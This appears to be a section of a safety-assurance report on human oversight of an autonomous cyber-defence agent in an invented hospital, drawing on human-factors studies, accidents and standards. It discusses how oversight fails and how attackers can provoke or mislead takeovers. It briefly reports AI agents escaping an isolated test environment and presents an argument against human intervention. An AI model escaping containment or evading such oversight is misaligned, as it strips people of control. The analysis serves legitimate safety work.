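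Wickens and colleagues object that the simulated failure was a valve that did not close, while the software under test kept working. They would expect good support software to help people deal with a broken valve. In the situation awareness test, operators had to say which readings were important, but not what those readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues accept that their own analysis included no real operators in complex workplaces, and they leave open how far the effect applies there.

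The objection about the valve matters most for network defence, because the hospital needs to know how its analysts perform when the agent is wrong, and the nuclear experiment did not test that. The experiment does suggest that a properly working agent may help trained analysts with a difficult attack. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce from experimental data how people will perform in them. If they are right, a safety case cannot take its figure for how many mistakes analysts catch from a student experiment or a nuclear simulator.

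### Alert fatigue in security operations centres

Analysts with alert fatigue respond more slowly or less carefully because most alerts come to nothing. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that analysts called false were technically correct, but the activity they detected had an innocent cause, such as an administrator scanning the network for weaknesses. Analysts could recognise these alarms only if they knew what was normal in their organisation.

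The 99% in the title comes from what analysts said, not from a count of alarms. Interviews can't show how many real attacks tired analysts overlook. They suggest that more sensitive detection would not help much, because the tools already detect events correctly but analysts lack context.

An agent that filters alerts could reduce this fatigue but increase complacency. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 alerts a day and the agent closes 950 as harmless. The analysts can give the remaining 50 far more attention, and a larger share of them will be real. But if the agent has mistaken an intruder's activity for harmless, the evidence is among the 950 alerts that nobody has a reason to open. The analysts' measured performance on the 50 would improve even if the agent had started to miss more attacks.

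### Reviewing what an AI system produces

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people may expect from human oversight: that a person will take over when the AI fails, that they will detect its errors, or that the two together will perform better than either alone. The last is the most demanding, because the person has to correct the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

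*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person working with an AI system did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI tended to improve the result, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make it worse. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as an analyst does when asked to approve a containment action.

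This is evidence against using human review to improve average accuracy, but a safety case may have a different aim. Suppose the hospital's agent makes 1,000 containment decisions and gets 50 wrong. Analysts correct 30 of those mistakes but wrongly reverse 40 good decisions, so errors rise from 50 to 60. The review was still worthwhile if the 30 corrections kept the drug-order server running and the 40 new errors briefly let minor malware stay on office computers. The experiments mostly count errors equally, but the hospital should weigh them by the harm they cause.

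Reviewers also struggle to decide how much to check. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the kinds of mistake they expected the AI to make. The study recorded participants' experiences but did not measure how many errors they found.

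Bainbridge describes an older experiment with a similar difficulty. People performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. Selective checking avoids this extra work, but it requires reviewers to know where the AI is weak. Like sampling alerts, it is also less reliable against an intruder who imitates the cases that analysts skip.

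Approval requests from an agent combine several of these problems. They can arrive frequently, they usually include the agent's explanation of why the action is needed, and approving them is nearly always correct. If 98 requests in 100 are sound, an analyst who approves all of them without reading is right 98% of the time. The hospital would have to look at the unsound requests separately to discover that the approval step wasn't stopping them.

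Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to prevent it. This applies to an analyst who formally approves hundreds of actions a shift and has seconds to consider each.

### Training, explanations and judging first

Training can restore some of the practice that automation removes. Bainbridge recommends short periods of manual work in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A hospital that buys an agent to save on staff may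 be reluctant to spend money on that training.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had seen an aid fail in training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although some complacency remained. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so staff who receive it may do better than the participants did.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and further automation can each make a problem worse. Bainbridge had already given the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to fill the gaps in written procedures, which cannot cover every event.

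Explanations often change how much people trust an AI system without helping them see when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments. A wrong answer can come with a fluent and plausible explanation. In network defence, an attacker may also have written some of the text the agent bases its explanation on.

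Better evidence supports making people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related methods, in which people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in order to make meals healthier. Taken together, the three methods led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were shown the advice with an explanation, though they still sometimes followed it. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the result may not hold for analysts who supervise automation all day.

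Forming an independent view first also takes time. If an analyst at the hospital needs 15 minutes to assess an alert, doing this for every containment action would use up most of a 20-minute window before the agent could act. The method suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to roll back the records server once the intruder has been cut off.

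## What goes wrong when a person takes over

A person who notices a failure in time can still make it worse. A takeover has six steps: an alarm, attention, understanding, a choice, an action and stabilisation. Stabilisation means returning the system to a steady state and keeping it there. The table follows an analyst at the invented hospital after the agent has wrongly isolated the server that carries drug orders.

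| Step | What the analyst has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Receive a sign of trouble | The agent logs the isolation as a success, so no alarm sounds |
| Attention | Leave other work and look | The analyst is on the phone about another alert |
| Understanding | See that the agent made a mistake | The server's logs stopped arriving when the agent cut it off |
| Choice | Decide whether to reconnect the server | The analyst suspects an intruder and leaves it disconnected |
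| Action | Reconnect it | The analyst's account lacks the necessary permission |
| Stabilisation | Check that orders reach the wards, and stop a repeat | The agent isolates the server again ten minutes later |

If the analyst completes each step 95% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, only 74% of takeovers work.

The alarm telling a person to take over can come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their automation. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Some automation fails silently, with no request. According to *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of driving research, silent failures affect both how quickly drivers take over and how well they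 control the car afterwards.

### Takeover times in driving studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the first appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

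Drivers holding a phone or other device were 1.33 seconds slower to take over than those who were not. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so a hospital that repeats the same drill will underestimate how long its analysts need in their first real emergency.

People also take over more slowly when they have more time. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency, and the longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A safety case therefore cannot rely on a takeover time measured in a different situation.

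Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Each driver was asked both while reading a newspaper and while monitoring the car. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 in the longest. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to allow for the whole range rather than the average. Eriksson warns that too little notice, such as seven seconds, can make drivers swerve or brake harshly when they don't need to.

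*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so the slowest drivers matter most. The meta-analysis also found a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread of a group's takeover times, so a condition that slows people down tends to produce more very slow responses.

### Taking the controls and regaining control

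Researchers can record a takeover as complete before the driver has regained control. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* gives one definition of a successful takeover, in which the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2° or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. A startled driver can meet this definition just by grabbing the wheel.

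In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, a simulated driving experiment, between 17.9% and 25.6% of participants took over before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither they nor the car was monitoring it. Fewer than 2.6% did this when they had been asked earlier to start monitoring. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. Other researchers found stabilisation so difficult in some situations that they recommended stopping the car automatically without asking the driver.

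A security operations centre that counts an analyst's acknowledgement of an alert as the response repeats the mistake in the stopwatch measurement. The driving figures can't be used to estimate analysts' times, because a driver who looks up can see the road, while an analyst has to search several sets of records to locate an intruder.

### A supervisor who was not watching

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second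 at that point, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

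The software's warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, so an operator could have helped only by watching the road throughout. Uber's design depended on continuous attention from a person who had almost nothing to do. The hospital would repeat this design if its agent paused over uncertain cases on the assumption that an analyst was already looking at them.

### Control returned in a confusing state

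On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose lift. The co-pilot who took over raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, then hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

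The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood that they had stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the system treated the readings as invalid. When a pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

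The crew had several minutes and working controls, but the takeover failed because they did not understand what was happening. The fault that disabled the autopilot also deprived the pilots of the information they needed to replace it. Similarly, when an agent hands over to an analyst because a server has stopped sending logs, the analyst does not have those logs either.

### A response that the designers had assumed

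Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it. Indonesian investigators found that such assumptions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

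The NTSB explained in 2019 why Boeing's testing had not shown the assumption to be wrong. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail surface as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out the cause while dealing with several alarms.

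MCAS could also start again after each correction, and the Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, as the procedure required, but then could not move the surface by hand. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. The design relied on almost every crew being able to do the same.

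A hospital that tests its analysts with one clear fault on a quiet network would overestimate them in the same way. A realistic drill would include the other alarms the fault causes, phone calls from the wards, and an agent that repeats its mistake after the analyst reverses it.

### Overriding a machine that was right

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates opposite manoeuvres between two aircraft. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

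Either plan would have kept the aircraft apart. Under the controller's plan, only the Russian aircraft would have changed height, and under the TCAS plan the two would have moved in opposite directions. They collided because the Russian crew followed the controller and the other crew followed TCAS, which sent both aircraft in the same direction. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised, and German investigators found that the international rules on using it were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed the rules in 2003 to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

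An analyst could disrupt a coordinated defence in a similar way. Suppose the hospital's agent isolates the main drug-order server and redirects the orders to a backup. If an analyst notices the unusual traffic to the backup and blocks it, the wards can't use either server.

The aviation rule supports obeying a machine when its task is narrow, there is little time and the person cannot see everything it has taken into account. Stopping a fast-spreading program may meet these conditions. The rule gives much less support for obeying an agent with wide authority over a network, whose decisions may affect the hospital for hours and depend on facts that only the staff know.

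### Stopping a system that nobody understood

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to a technician who had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new code started an old function that kept sending orders after they were filled.

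Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the program continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too.

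*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that automation can increase "tight coupling", in which one action triggers the next and people have little time, visibility or opportunity to intervene. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but could not see what was producing the orders. Even without knowing the cause, they could have limited the loss by cutting the system off from the market. A security centre has a harder choice, because disconnecting a faulty automated defence system also leaves the network without that defence.

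### Tasks with no manual mode

Some machines do work that nobody could do by hand. Engineers make certain fighter aircraft aerodynamically unstable to improve their agility. A small change in pitch then grows unless something corrects it. If a disturbance doubled every 0.15 seconds, for example, it would grow about a hundredfold in one second. A pilot cannot make corrections fast enough, so computers adjust the control surfaces many times a second to keep the aircraft stable, while the pilot chooses where to go.

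The X-29, an experimental aircraft of this kind that NASA flew in the 1980s, had three digital flight-control computers, each with an analogue backup. If too many digital computers failed, the analogue ones took over. A safety case for such an aircraft can count the backup computers as a safeguard, but not a pilot flying without any flight-control computers.

In network defence, nobody can filter a flood of traffic packet by packet, or compare every login with the account owner's past behaviour. Giving an analyst the option to switch to manual control does not make either task possible.

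### Manual operation of a network under attack

Even manual network defence relies on software for detection. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a system of defensive agents, human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the best remedy. People also know things that the logs do not record. An analyst can phone the imaging department to ask whether someone planned the overnight transfer of scans, and a hospital manager can decide whether to cancel operations while staff rebuild a server.

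Whether people can contain an attack by hand depends on its size. Suppose a self-spreading program doubles the number of infected machines every five minutes, and an analyst needs two minutes to isolate each one. While n machines are infected and still connected, the program adds about 0.14n a minute and the analyst removes 0.5. The two rates are equal when

n = 0.5 / 0.14 ≈ 3.6

The analyst can contain three infected machines but will fall further behind with four. An agent that isolates one machine every two seconds could keep up with more than 200. Both figures assume the defender already knows which machines are infected.

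The analyst could instead disconnect a whole building with one command. This would keep the program from leaving the building, but it would also cut off every bedside monitor and ward workstation inside. An analyst working manually during a large attack therefore has to take a few drastic actions in place of many small ones, which is safe only if the wards can work without the network for a while.

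Switching off the agent also returns its other work to the staff. If the hospital receives 1,000 alerts a day and the agent normally closes 950, its two analysts now face about 42 an hour and can together clear eight. By the end of an eight-hour shift, about 270 alerts would be waiting. Blocks that the agent was renewing might lapse, and the staff might lose track of which accounts it had been watching. Turning off the agent also removes protective software, which intruders often try to disable themselves before they encrypt files.

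### The argument against intervening during an attack

Some researchers who design autonomous defenders argue that a person who intervenes during an attack may increase the harm. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov accept that agents can cause unintended damage, but doubt that people working by hand can respond at the speed and scale some attacks require. They look to training and algorithmic constraints to make the agents safer.

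Kott thinks adding a human supervisor who can step in is "unlikely to produce positive outcomes". He compares the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears in the road. The passenger has driven little since buying the car and is probably less alert than its software, so grabbing the wheel would make a collision more likely. He thinks a network supervisor's chances are even worse, because driving was designed for human abilities, while network events are too brief and too numerous for a person to handle.

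He still sees a need for outside human help if malware overwhelms an agent, and he wants a clear protocol for passing responsibility to a remote centre and back. In a talk, Kott (2022) said that a defender built into a vehicle can respond at once, even when cut off from outside contact. An outside centre could provide capabilities that the defender lacks, but its help may arrive too late.

Whether intervention reduces harm depends on how often each party is wrong and what their mistakes cost. Let e be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, d the share of those that the analyst corrects, and f the share of right actions that the analyst wrongly overrides. Let A be the harm that a correction prevents and B the harm that a wrongful override causes. Intervention reduces harm on average if

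e × d × A > (1 − e) × f × B

Suppose an automated agent is wrong in 1% of its actions, and an analyst corrects 80% of those errors but also overrides 5% of its correct actions. In 1,000 actions, the analyst makes eight corrections and about 50 wrongful overrides, so intervention helps only if a correction prevents more than about six times the harm that a wrongful override causes. If the agent is wrong in 10% of its actions and the analyst's rates stay the same, there are 80 corrections and 45 wrongful overrides. Intervention then helps if a correction prevents more than about 56% of the harm that a wrongful override causes.

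Kott's comparison is persuasive when the agent is rarely wrong. But the agent's average error rate may not apply to the attack in progress, especially if the intruder has found a method the agent handles badly. A and B also differ between machines.

The car comparison also understates how long events often last. A car avoids a pedestrian in a second or two, but an agent may fight an intruder for hours, as the nearly three-hour gap in the Hugging Face intrusion suggests. In that time, an analyst can leave the agent's current action alone and change what it does next. Kott allows for this when he says a supervisor can adjust an agent's goals and constraints while it runs. Doing so during an attack is also a real-time intervention, and it can go wrong if the analyst has misunderstood the situation.

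Kott supports his conclusion with an analogy and has no measurements of people intervening in an agent's work. Defenders have often had the opposite worry: *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) reports that they hesitated to adopt autonomous tools for fear of disrupting the services those tools protect. Researchers could compare the two risks using a measure suggested by Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*. It adds up how much of a system's function survives over the course of a mission and divides the total by what full function would have given:

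R = ∫F(t)dt / (F(0) × T)

Here F(t) is the system's function at time t, and T is the length of the mission. Suppose the hospital's agent, left alone, reduces the network to 70% of its function for two hours of a ten-hour period, so R is 0.94. An analyst who correctly reverses the agent's action after one hour raises R to 0.97. If the analyst is wrong to reverse it, the intruder gets back in and the network runs at 40% for three of the remaining hours, so R falls to 0.79. A wrong reversal lowers R by 0.15, five times the 0.03 gained from a correct one, so intervening raises R on average only if the analyst is right more than five times in six. Because R is an average, it can stay high despite a short but dangerous failure, such as ten minutes in which no ward can see a patient's allergies.

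### Falling back outside the design conditions

In remotely driven vehicles, the human fallback can fail just when it is needed. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote driver. If the radio link then fails, the remote driver can no longer steer, and the automation may not be able to stop the car safely because the car is already outside the conditions it was designed for. The researchers propose allowing remote driving only where the car can still reach a state of minimal risk without the link.

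The hospital's agent could create the same problem by calling an analyst whenever it meets an unfamiliar attack. The analyst signs in through the hospital's directory servers. If the intruder disables those servers, the analyst is locked out, and the agent has no help with an attack it has already failed to recognise. The attack may also be unfamiliar to the analyst, because the agent has handled all the ordinary ones.

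### Attackers who provoke a takeover

An intruder can deliberately make people take over from an automated defender, whereas roadworks confuse a self-driving car only by accident. Suppose an intruder on the hospital's reception computer sends suspicious traffic that seems to come from ward workstations. The agent isolates the workstations one after another, and nurses start to call. The analysts see the agent disconnecting healthy machines in the middle of the night and switch it off, which is reasonable given what they can see. With the agent off, the intruder moves to the records server.

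An intruder who knows what makes the agent hand over to a person can trigger a handover deliberately. If the agent hands over whenever its confidence falls below a set level, a burst of ambiguous activity may be enough. An intruder can also deceive the analyst without any technical skill, for example by phoning, pretending to be a surgeon and demanding that the analyst reconnect a machine.

The person who takes over may also have false information. Kott warns that sophisticated malware may begin by disrupting or forging a system's communications with its remote monitoring centre. An analyst there could then reverse a correct automated action because the forged data make the machine look healthy.

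In a safety case, the risk of such takeovers cannot be estimated from how often they happen in normal operation, because the attacker chooses when to cause one. Analysts can reduce the danger by treating a sudden run of wrongful disconnections as a possible attack, and by stopping the agent from isolating ward machines while letting it defend the rest of the network.

### Many takeovers at once

Staffing plans often assume that takeovers happen independently. Suppose three analysts at a security company support agents in 200 hospitals. Each agent needs an analyst to take over for an hour once every 30 days on average. If the takeovers are independent, more than three hospitals need help at once only about 0.02% of the time.

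A new self-spreading program or a flaw in the shared agent could cause 50 of those hospitals to ask for help at the same time. With three analysts, the last hospitals would wait 16 hours. The company could not foresee this from its records of ordinary months, when analysts would have answered almost every request immediately.

Remote operators of automated cars may face a similar overload. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop and need help. The operator has to find out what happened, judge whether the cause has gone, and decide whether the car can safely rejoin traffic. They may have to do this for several cars at once, with incomplete data and after a long period with little to do. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

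A failure in defensive software has already forced staff to do a huge amount of manual work without warning. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's protection software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not download the corrected version because they crashed each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

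## How the safety argument changes when no person can step in

If the hospital cannot rely on its analysts to take over, it can no longer claim credit for them in its safety case and has to reduce risk by the same amount in another way. Suppose the agent makes 500 decisions a year to isolate vital machines, such as the server that carries drug orders, and 1% of them, or five, are wrong. If an analyst catches 90% of these errors before the wards need the machine, 0.5 harmful errors remain a year, or one every two years. Without the analyst, all five are harmful. To get back to 0.5 by improving the agent alone, the hospital has to cut the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1%.

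The same calculation in general form is

H = N × e × (1 − d)

where H is the number of harmful errors a year, N the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, and d the share of errors that someone or something corrects in time. A better agent lowers e, but the hospital can also lower N by putting some machines beyond the agent's reach, or raise d with an automatic check. It could combine all three. With 250 decisions, an error rate of 0.5% and a check that catches 60% of errors, H is again 0.5.

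The assumption that analysts catch 90% of the agent's errors was probably too generous. An analyst handling six alerts an hour has an 81% chance of acting within the 60 minutes that the wards can manage without the drug-order server. If analysts also judge only 80% of cases correctly, they catch about 65% of the agent's errors, and about 1.8 a year get through and cause harm. A hospital that needed no more than 0.5 a year would have missed that limit even with analysts able to step in.

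The risk of missed attacks needs a separate calculation, because an agent that never isolates anything makes no wrongful isolations. Analysts could already offer almost no protection against a program that spreads through the network in one minute, so the hospital loses almost nothing by removing that protection from the safety case.

### How other industries limit credit for people

Older industries also rely on people to rescue a failing system, but their rules limit how much engineers can count on that rescue. Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of a car's electronics. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how able the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time, which the standard calls controllability. The three ratings determine an integrity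 level from A to D, the strictest, which sets how rigorously engineers have to develop and test the system.

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the standard's table of ratings. At the highest severity and exposure, controllability changes the required level as follows:

| Controllability | Required integrity level |
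|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | B |
| C2, normally controllable | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | D |

A hazard qualifies as C2 if at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, and as C1 if at least 99% can, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. A hazard of this severity and exposure therefore still needs level B even when nearly every driver could avoid the harm.

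Brewer and colleagues applied the table to a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Four of the five hazards they identified, including the system cutting out without warning, need level B when the driver is paying attention and level D when the driver is not. The fifth, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, needs level D even with an attentive driver. These ratings apply even to cars whose drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout, because Brewer and colleagues treat inattention as misuse that designers should foresee. By the same reasoning, the hospital cannot claim credit for its analysts just because their job description tells them to watch the agent.

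The credit also depends on what else is working. When a braking fault pulls the car sideways, the hazard needs only level B because the driver is assumed to still be able to steer. When a steering fault causes a similar movement, the hazard needs level D. An analyst who can reach the drug-order server only through the network that the agent controls is more like the driver who can't steer.

Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on rating the controllability of cars with no driver, so they chose C3. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, object that this imposes strict and expensive requirements on parts that are unrelated to the automation and fail in the same ways as before. They propose a new definition of controllability for cars without a human, but accept that it must not introduce new risks. They are right that the parts have not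 changed, but a fault that a driver used to correct is more dangerous once nobody corrects it. A lower rating makes sense only if something else has taken over the driver's job.

Designers who replace a human operator may not know everything the operator was expected to do. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a company that fits a self-driving kit to an ordinary car. The car's makers assumed that a competent driver would press the brake pedal harder if the power assistance failed, keep control after a tyre burst, and steer to a stop in the dark if the headlights went out. The kit removes that driver, and its makers may never have seen the analysis that lists these assumptions. They have to recover the assumptions and build the same abilities into the automation, or find another argument for safety. If they cannot get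 the original analysis, Koopman, Kane and Black advise them to study how each component could fail and to treat defects reported in similar cars as failures that could happen in theirs.

The hospital's security products may also depend on assumptions of this kind. Its backup software may rely on an administrator to notice when a backup fails, and analysts may restart a stuck log collector every few weeks without recording it. The agent won't watch for failed backups or restart the collector unless someone assigns it those tasks. Old support tickets would show some of this work.

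By convention, engineers at refineries and chemical plants claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for an operator who responds to an ordinary alarm. They claim that much only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed, and the operator has a clear instruction and enough time to follow it. An analyst who is free has a 99% chance of reconnecting the drug-order server in time, which would suggest a hundredfold reduction, but the convention would allow only tenfold. The 81% chance during a normal shift supports only about fivefold.

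Designers of nuclear plants do not count on operators to act during the first part of an accident, often the first 30 minutes, though the period varies between countries. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for that long. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case does not depend on it, so they have time to work out what has happened. Designers also cannot make up for weak automatic protection by adding an urgent step to the operators' instructions.

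Under a 30-minute rule, the hospital could not count on analysts to stop the intruder who reaches the records server in 20 minutes, although a free analyst has a 58% chance of stopping that intruder. The rule ignores some real help, but it also keeps the hospital from relying on a figure that falls to 28% when the analysts are busy. Neither the ten-minute nor the 30-minute limit comes from measurements of security analysts, so the hospital should treat them as examples of how to set a limit and test its own.

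### What assurance guidance asks for

Guidance on autonomous systems sets similar limits without numbers. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, gives developers the objective that "safety-related demands on people interacting with the platform are reasonable" (PLT3-1). The platform is the complete system that people use. The club adds that nobody can make a system safe by asking people to do unreasonable things. A task for any member of the public should be less demanding than one for trained and certified staff. Developers can use general data on human reliability, speed and attentiveness to judge what is reasonable.

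The objective leaves developers to decide and justify what "reasonable" means in their own case, which the response-window test can partly determine. The hospital can reasonably ask an analyst to reconnect a server within an hour, but its safety case cannot depend on the analyst stopping a self-spreading program within a minute. The club acknowledges that its objectives still have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

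The University of York's SACE method covers the whole safety argument for a system that makes decisions without direct human control. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to define the operating context, meaning what the system may do by itself and in which conditions and scenarios. Developers then argue that the system is safe within that context and remains safe outside it. A planned takeover by a person counts as operation outside the context. The developer has to show that the system recognises when it has reached the boundary, that control changes hands safely, and that there is a strategy for minimising risk beyond the boundary.

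For the hospital's agent, the operating context might include a list of machines, the kinds of attack it has faced in tests, and working logs from every directory server. If two directory servers stop sending logs at 3 a.m., the agent is outside its context. A safety case is incomplete if it states only that the agent will then alert an analyst. It also has to show that the network stays safe until the analyst understands the problem. In *Defining safe system response to changes*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy warns that handing control back to an operator may be the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others. Its practical guidance on this point is still "to be determined".

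Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the developer's list of hazards is complete. This evidence matters more without a human fallback, because a person might improvise a response to a hazard that nobody had listed. Their method covers work done before the system goes into use, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues built partly on SACE, combines that system argument with arguments about the ethics of using the AI and about the model itself. Human oversight is one of several controls in the system argument, alongside redundancy, diversity and monitoring, so an argument without it can keep the same structure. The case for an agent built on a general-purpose language model would need evidence about both the model and the hospital, because a vendor's tests of the model cannot show how long a ward can work without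 a server. The ethics argument would have to justify trade-offs such as disconnecting ward computers to keep patients' records private.

### Five claims for the hospital's agent

Without a person to step in, the hospital could base its safety case on five claims:

- The agent's authority is limited.
- Its errors are rare enough.
- An automatic check catches its errors, or staff can reverse them before they cause harm.
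- The hospital monitors the assumptions behind these claims.
- Not acting against attacks would be worse.

The first three claims set N, e and d in the formula. Limiting the agent's authority reduces the number of decisions that could harm a patient. For example, the hospital might forbid the agent to isolate bedside monitors, or to isolate the main drug-order server and its backup at the same time. The hospital needs a complete list of the agent's permissions, evidence that something outside the agent enforces them, and the results of serious attempts to get round these limits. A design document is not enough, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that the company believed was isolated.

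Every restriction on the agent also helps an intruder. If the agent may never isolate a bedside monitor, an intruder who takes over a monitor can attack other machines from it without being cut off. The hospital would have to contain that intruder in another way, perhaps by allowing monitors to connect only to the nurses' station on their own ward.

To show that errors are rare enough, the hospital needs an error rate measured on decisions like those the agent will face, with wrongful isolations and missed attacks counted separately. Demonstrating a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of trials. Even then, an attacker can choose conditions that the trials did not include, so an agent that was wrong in only one of its past 1,000 decisions could be wrong in every decision once an intruder has learned how to fool it.

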